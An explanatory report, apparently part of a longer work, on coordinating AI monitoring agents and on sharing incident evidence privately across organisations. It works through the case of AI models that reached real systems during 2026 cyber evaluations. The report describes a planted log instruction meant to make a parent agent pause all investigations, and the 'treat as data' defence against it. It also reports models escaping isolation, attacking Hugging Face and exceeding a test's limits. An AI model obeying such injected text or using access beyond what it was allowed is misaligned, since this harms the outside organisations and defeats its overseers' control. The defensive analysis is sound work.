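### How a parent can fail

**The parent becomes a bottleneck.** If a parent spends ten seconds on each concern, 1,000 concerns will take it nearly three hours. Ordinary software can first use fingerprints to group exact duplicates, leaving the parent fewer cases to judge. A large company could also have a parent for each group of services, with another parent above them to look for links between groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest splitting their Advisor in a similar way but haven't tested it.

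The parent can also lose time waiting for monitors. In the system Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for a whole set of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything, and the lead agent couldn't redirect the others while it waited. If each of eight monitors independently has a 95% chance of answering within a minute, the chance that all eight do is only 66%. A parent should act on the answers it has and add the others when they arrive.

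**The parent stops working.** If monitors wait for permission to investigate, a crash of the parent can leave every fault without an investigator. It is safer for a monitor to start on its own if it hears nothing within, say, 30 seconds. Each pause, like a claim, should expire unless the parent renews it. If the parent fails, the monitors will then duplicate some work but still investigate the faults. The parent should keep its links and assignments in a separate record so that a replacement can continue from them. It also shouldn't depend on the systems it helps investigate. If the parent in the example logged in with credential 12, it would fail along with the eight services.

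An attacker can do more harm through a parent than through one monitor. For example, a log entry might contain a planted instruction to pause every security investigation. Zhang and colleagues prompted the Advisor to treat the text of the Workers' code as data, never as instructions. A prompt alone is weak protection, so the surrounding software should also limit the orders the parent can give.

**A summary can leave out the decisive detail.** *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make AI agents cheaper to run, points out that compressing an agent's memory too much can remove information it needs for a correct decision. If the parent in the example received only "picture problems" from the pictures monitor, it would probably merge the disk fault with the credential fault.

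Sending the parent everything doesn't work well either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the Advisor did worse when it had to search the full record itself, although that version also limited how much it could read per round. A sensible compromise is to send exact values in fixed fields and attach the original logs, which the parent can open when two concerns almost match.

Old evidence can become useful again. In one CORAL run, where agents shared notes without a parent, an agent added a useful feature to a program and described it in a note. A version without the feature then took the lead, and the best version lacked the feature for 33 attempts. An agent then reread the note and restored the feature, which improved the score. Two other agents later repeated the repair for no further gain. Nobody was responsible for deciding which agent should use the idea in the note.

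**The parent imposes a wrong theory on everyone.** A parent that wrongly suspects the network can send all eight monitors to look for network trouble, when in isolation they might have followed several theories. It can reduce this risk by passing on measurements instead of conclusions, as HockeyStack's agents do, and by asking one monitor to test the strongest rival explanation. The parent should also state in advance what result would disprove its theory. For example, a successful login with credential 12 at 10:10 would disprove the theory that the credential expired at 10:00.

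A parent that keeps one long conversation may have trouble revising its earlier conclusions. In another CORAL run, the agents made their last improvement after 231 million tokens but continued until they had used a billion. They repeatedly declared their solutions optimal. Restarting them didn't help, because each resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. An Advisor that starts afresh each round doesn't carry over its old reasoning, but it can still repeat a mistake if the summary presents a guess as fact. So the parent's record should label each guess and include the evidence for it.

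### Assigning work or suggesting links

A parent with less authority might only tell the payments monitor that its concern resembles the sign-in concern, and let the payments monitor decide whether to stop. Microsoft's DiLink works this way with human engineers. The monitor can use knowledge that the parent lacks to reject a bad link, but it can also ignore a good one and continue duplicate work.

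The better choice depends on how likely the link is to be correct. Suppose a correct link saves one investigation, and a false merge costs as much as two because the parent only pauses the work. When the parent suggests a link, the monitor accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones, and reading the suggestion costs a twentieth of an investigation. If *p* is the probability that the link is correct, the expected saving from each approach, in investigations, is:

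- assigning: *p* − 2(1 − *p*)
- suggesting: 0.9*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) − 0.05

At a probability of 70%, assigning saves 0.1 investigations on average and suggesting saves 0.52. Assigning is better above about 92%, and below about 23% even a suggestion does more harm than good. If a false merge were as bad as ten extra investigations, the parent would need to be more than 98% sure before assigning.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues don't settle whether assignments or suggestions work better, because the Workers received no proposals when assignments were removed. SwarmResearch comes closer to testing suggestions. Its coordinator chooses each agent's starting point and shares selected information, but is told not to assign specific ideas. SwarmResearch averaged 1,276 cycles on the short program, compared with 1,112 for the system with assignments. But its agents also continue old conversations,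 so the difference may have little to do with the coordinator's authority.

A company can give a parent different powers for different actions. Pausing an investigation is easy to reverse, so the parent could order a pause when it is fairly sure of a link and only suggest one when it is less sure. Repairs need a binding assignment to one monitor, even when the diagnosis is uncertain. If only the lead has permission to renew credential 12, a second monitor that reaches the same diagnosis can't undo the repair by renewing the credential again.

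## Finding a shared incident when the evidence cannot be pooled

A coordinating parent has to read every monitor's findings, which is rarely possible when the monitors belong to different companies. Sharing logs carries privacy and security risks, and a company may not want its rivals to know that anything is wrong. The companies can still look for a common fault by comparing a small part of each monitor's concern.

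Suppose a bank and an airline use login software from the same supplier, and a faulty update stops both companies' customers from signing in. Neither company knows about the other's trouble. They could discover the connection in several ways, listed below roughly from the one that reveals most to the one that reveals least.

### Publishing or exchanging findings

In a public register, each company describes its fault for anyone to read. The airline's engineers could find the bank's entry and skip most of their own investigation. A company that hasn't noticed any trouble could learn that it should check its login software. But attackers can read the register too. The bank could withhold the most dangerous details, just as the Linux kernel's rule on bugs found with AI requires people to withhold reproducers.

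Companies that want to reveal less can exchange fingerprints, such as a short code computed from the supplier's name, the software version and the error. If the bank and the airline get the same code, they may share a fault and can decide how much more to show each other. The rest of their evidence stays private. But anyone who knows how to compute the code may be able to work out what it stands for.

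### Why plain hashes leak

Companies might try to hide the details by hashing them. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly run the calculation backwards. Hashing protects a long random value but not one that somebody can guess.

Suppose the bank publishes the hash of a failing server's internet address. The older, still common type of address has about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in about four seconds and find the match. Fault descriptions are even easier to guess. With 1,000 suppliers, 100 software versions and 50 kinds of error, there are only 5 million combinations.

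A *keyed hash* includes a secret key in the calculation, so people without the key can't test their guesses. The bank and the airline need the same key to get the same code for the same fault, so each can still test guesses about the other's codes. In a group of fifty companies, one dishonest member could test guesses about the codes of all the others.

The group can reduce the risk by sending its codes to an outside matcher that doesn't have the key. The matcher learns which companies have a code in common and how often each code appears, but not what the codes mean. It notifies only the companies whose codes match. This protection fails if the matcher and any one member work together.

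### Private set intersection

*Private set intersection* lets two companies find the items that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. One common version uses secret exponents. Suppose the bank suspects a certificate, the login update and a storage region, while the airline suspects the login update and a network switch. The steps are as follows:

1. Both companies turn each item into a number by the same public rule. The bank's list becomes 12, 25 and 40, and the airline's becomes 25 and 70. The login update is 25 on both lists.
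2. Each company chooses a secret exponent. The bank chooses 3 and the airline chooses 5.
3. Each raises its numbers to that power, divides by 107 and keeps the remainders. The bank sends 16, 3 and 14 to the airline, which sends back 56 and 68.
4. Each does the same to the numbers it received, using its own exponent. The airline turns the bank's numbers into 83, 29 and 42 and returns them in the same order. The bank turns the airline's numbers into 29 and 66.
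5. The bank finds 29 on both lists. It was second on the list that the airline returned, so the shared item is the login update.

The method works because the order of the exponents doesn't matter:

(*x*³)⁵ = (*x*⁵)³ = *x*¹⁵

The bank learns that the airline also suspects the login update and has one other item on its list, but not what that item is. The airline learns only that the bank's list has three items, unless the bank tells it about the match. Real systems need far larger numbers, because anyone could quickly try every exponent in this example.

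A dishonest company can still test guesses by adding them to its list. If the airline wanted to know which suppliers the bank was having trouble with, it could list every supplier it could think of and ask the bank for any matches. Limiting the length of each list would help, as would requiring each item to be signed by the monitor that recorded it.

Comparing lists in pairs also takes a lot of work in a large group. In *Privacy-Preserving Sharing and Correlation of Security Alerts*, Lincoln, Porras and Shmatikov (2004) wanted a method that would work across the whole internet. They give the example of DShield, a centre that collected security alerts from volunteers. In April 2003 it had about 2,000 regular contributors, who sent 5 to 10 million alerts a day. Comparing lists privately between every pair of contributors would have taken about 2 million comparisons.

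In this scheme, contributors instead remove or disguise sensitive details before pooling their alerts. Taking part is easy because the scheme needs neither a trusted third party nor *secure multiparty computation*, the family of methods that includes private set intersection. However, privacy depends on how well contributors remove or disguise those details, and removing too much may also remove the evidence of a common fault.

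### Release after several reports

A group can also keep an item secret until a set number of companies have reported it. The simplest way is to trust a collector to count the reports, but the companies can avoid relying on the collector by splitting a decryption key.

Suppose the threshold is two and the key is 7. The companies use the line

*y* = 7 + 4*x*

which has a height of 7 where *x* is zero. The bank encrypts its report with the key and sends it to the collector with one point on the line, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 11. The collector can't find the key from this point, because lines through it can have any height at zero. The airline then sends its own encrypted report and the point where *x* is 3 and *y* is 19. The two points fix the line, so the collector can calculate the key and read both reports. A threshold of three would need a curve that takes three points to fix.

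The bank and the airline must use the same line without contacting each other, so each computes the line from the reported item with a keyed hash. Reports of different items fall on different lines and stay locked. As before, someone who has the hash key can test guesses about the item.

The threshold protects a company that is alone in reporting a fault, but it can hide a fault that several companies share. If a fault affects five companies and each has a 50% chance of noticing it, at least two will report it 81% of the time, but at least three only 50% of the time.

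One participant may also reach the threshold alone by using several names, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*, so a threshold is useful only if the group checks who its members are. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that could confirm only around 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

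### When the descriptions differ

Hashing, private set intersection and threshold release all depend on exact matches. If the bank records "login update 4.2" and the airline records "sign-in software, version 4.2", the two entries will produce unrelated codes. The methods will then find no match, and neither company will learn that the entries were similar. This is less of a problem with a public register, because a person or a language model can read both entries and recognise that they describe the same update.

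Companies are more likely to find a match if they agree on standard names and list several items for each concern, such as the supplier, the software version and the certificate's serial number. If they record times in fixed periods, each company should also list the neighbouring periods, so that times on either side of a boundary can still match.

But longer lists produce more false matches, especially on common items such as the name of a large cloud provider. The companies could ignore items that match on ordinary days, or require two uncommon items to match. Even then, they should treat a match as a reason to share more evidence, because they can't yet see whether their symptoms fit one cause.

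### Separate laboratories, one source

American public health laboratories largely avoid the problem of different descriptions by comparing bacteria instead of doctors' notes. Patients who eat the same contaminated food may live in different states, so each laboratory may see only a few of them. If the laboratories analyse the bacteria's DNA in the same way, they can recognise a common strain without exchanging patients' names.

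The laboratories do this through a network called PulseNet. It began in 1996 with 10 laboratories and covered one type of *E. coli* (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, 2001, *PulseNet*). By 2001 it covered four kinds of bacteria and included 46 state laboratories, two local ones and those of two federal agencies.

*Public Health Response to Multistate Salmonella Typhimurium Outbreak* describes how the network helped in 2018. On 5 February, staff at Iowa's state laboratory noticed they were receiving more samples than usual to test for *Salmonella*. DNA analysis showed that the bacteria were similar. Investigators interviewed patients, tested food and traced the illness to a grocery chain's packaged chicken salad. The chain had removed the salad from its Iowa stores by 9 February.

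PulseNet eventually linked 265 patients in eight states to the outbreak. Iowa had 240 of them, and the other seven states had fewer than four each on average. Those states might easily have missed the connection without the network. But the DNA match only showed which patients to consider together, so investigators needed the interviews and food tests to find the source.

Comparing DNA in this way seems to prevent illness, although the size of the effect is uncertain. *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program* studied a related American programme, in which laboratories upload the full DNA sequences of bacteria to a shared database. It estimated how many illnesses the programme had prevented each year by 2019:

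| Bacterium | Illnesses prevented a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| *Listeria* | 210 | 13% |
| *Salmonella* | about 19,800 | about 1.5% |

The evaluation estimated the total benefit in 2019 at nearly $500 million, a little over 1.5% of the burden of illness from foods that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. These figures come from a statistical model, not a count of outbreaks stopped. They depend on how many sequences laboratories had uploaded and on an allowance for unreported illnesses.

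*Listeria* had the largest percentage reduction and was also the most heavily sequenced relative to its number of illnesses. This fits the idea that a shared fingerprint works best when most cases are in the database, though two bacteria are too few to prove it.

### Monitoring across many organisations

AI agents that deal with each other on the open internet have no equivalent of PulseNet. Reid and colleagues examined this problem in an August 2026 report for the Australian government. When several organisations use a common platform, its operator can monitor how their agents interact. In an open environment no operator can do this, so a pattern spread across many organisations may be too faint for any of them to notice.

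The report is mainly about groups of agents that gain unusual capabilities or influence, but the same gap makes duplicate investigations more likely. In one example, an attacker tampers with a tool in a public registry, and within hours the harm reaches agents at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with each other. Each organisation would probably begin by investigating its own agents.

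Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations agree to share signals from their deployments, so that a pattern one organisation sees is available to the others. This could work even if the agents have no common system of identity. Participants would still have to settle what a signal contains and who may see it. They add that when a fault requires a joint response, operators lack a forum to organise it and legal cover for acting together.

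The report lists three early-stage approaches to monitoring that might fill the gap: monitoring spread across volunteers, statistical methods for incomplete data, and *federated aggregation*, in which organisations combine their results without pooling the underlying data.

Three companies could use a simple form of aggregation to find their total number of failed logins without revealing their individual counts. Suppose the counts are 4, 7 and 5. Each pair of companies agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the random numbers are 30, 12 and 8, the companies might report 42, −11 and −15. These add up to the correct total of 16 because the random numbers cancel.

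Such a total could reveal a rise in failures too small for any one company to notice. But it wouldn't show whether they had one cause, and if a company dropped out after the others had reported, the random numbers would no longer cancel.

Reid and colleagues drew their framework from existing research, so it doesn't measure how much duplicate work shared reporting would prevent.

### Four AI companies and one testing contractor

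Incidents in 2026 show how one problem can look like several when companies report separately. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own security tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' real systems.

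All three occurred in tests by Irregular, a contractor that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic said this resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular and that neither company had known about it.

Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website during a test that should have been offline (OpenAI, 2026). Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of a similar case from Irregular. Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular says in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* that it told the affected developers in late July.

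| Company | Learned of the incidents | Public statement | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August | About a week |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | About seven weeks |

The developers therefore heard privately within days, but the public statements were spread over 50 days. Google confirmed its case only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure. It did make sure that the three affected companies knew.

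There is strong evidence that all four developers were using the same contractor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each named Irregular, and Irregular confirmed Google's case. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic's wider search found four tests in which its models had reached the internet, all built by the same partner.

The evidence for a single misconfiguration is somewhat weaker because it rests mainly on Irregular's statements. In The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Irregular calls Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, and on 18 September it said that all four companies' cases were part of one issue. OpenAI supports this by saying that its own case and those of other developers occurred in the same testing environment. But "one issue" could mean a single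 wrong setting or the same mistake in several tests, and Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different test scenarios.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each also described a test in which a fictional target had the same name as a real company or website. These may have been the same test. An unnamed source told Griffin and Metz that OpenAI's breach occurred in the same evaluation as Anthropic's. The developers could have used private set intersection to check, without naming the outside company to each other, whether their models had reached the same one. Sharing plain hashes of the name would have been unsafe, because anyone with the hashes could hash a list of known website names and look for a match.

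Two other incidents that summer looked similar but had different causes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for a test, and some went beyond the test's limits. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, treats both as separate from Irregular's tests. Linking incidents by developer or model would have wrongly merged some of them, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in both the Institute's test and Irregular's.

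Press reports made such errors easy. Griffin and Metz mentioned the Hugging Face attack and then wrote that the incidents at all three companies involved Irregular, so a reader could have wrongly connected the attack to that contractor. The Straits Times contrasted configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with the escape at OpenAI but left out the case from Irregular's tests that OpenAI had announced on 4 August, so its readers could have missed a real link.

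The missing connection also affected how people interpreted the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four separate failures would concern how capable the models are, while one badly configured test environment concerns how companies manage a supplier.

Private matching would probably not have found the shared problem sooner. OpenAI and Meta learned of their cases from Irregular, so they apparently had no concerns to compare with Anthropic's. A rule that disclosed reports only after two had been filed would have kept Anthropic's discovery hidden. Irregular could warn the others because it had run tests for all of them, which suggests that a company should ask its suppliers early whether other customers may have the same fault.

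Public reports also helped. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had published an account of the Hugging Face attack, even though that attack had a different cause. Irregular's other customers had less information. When Martin asked the company on 7 August whether any more of them were affected, it would not say. Google already knew about its own case, but the public didn't learn of it for another six weeks.
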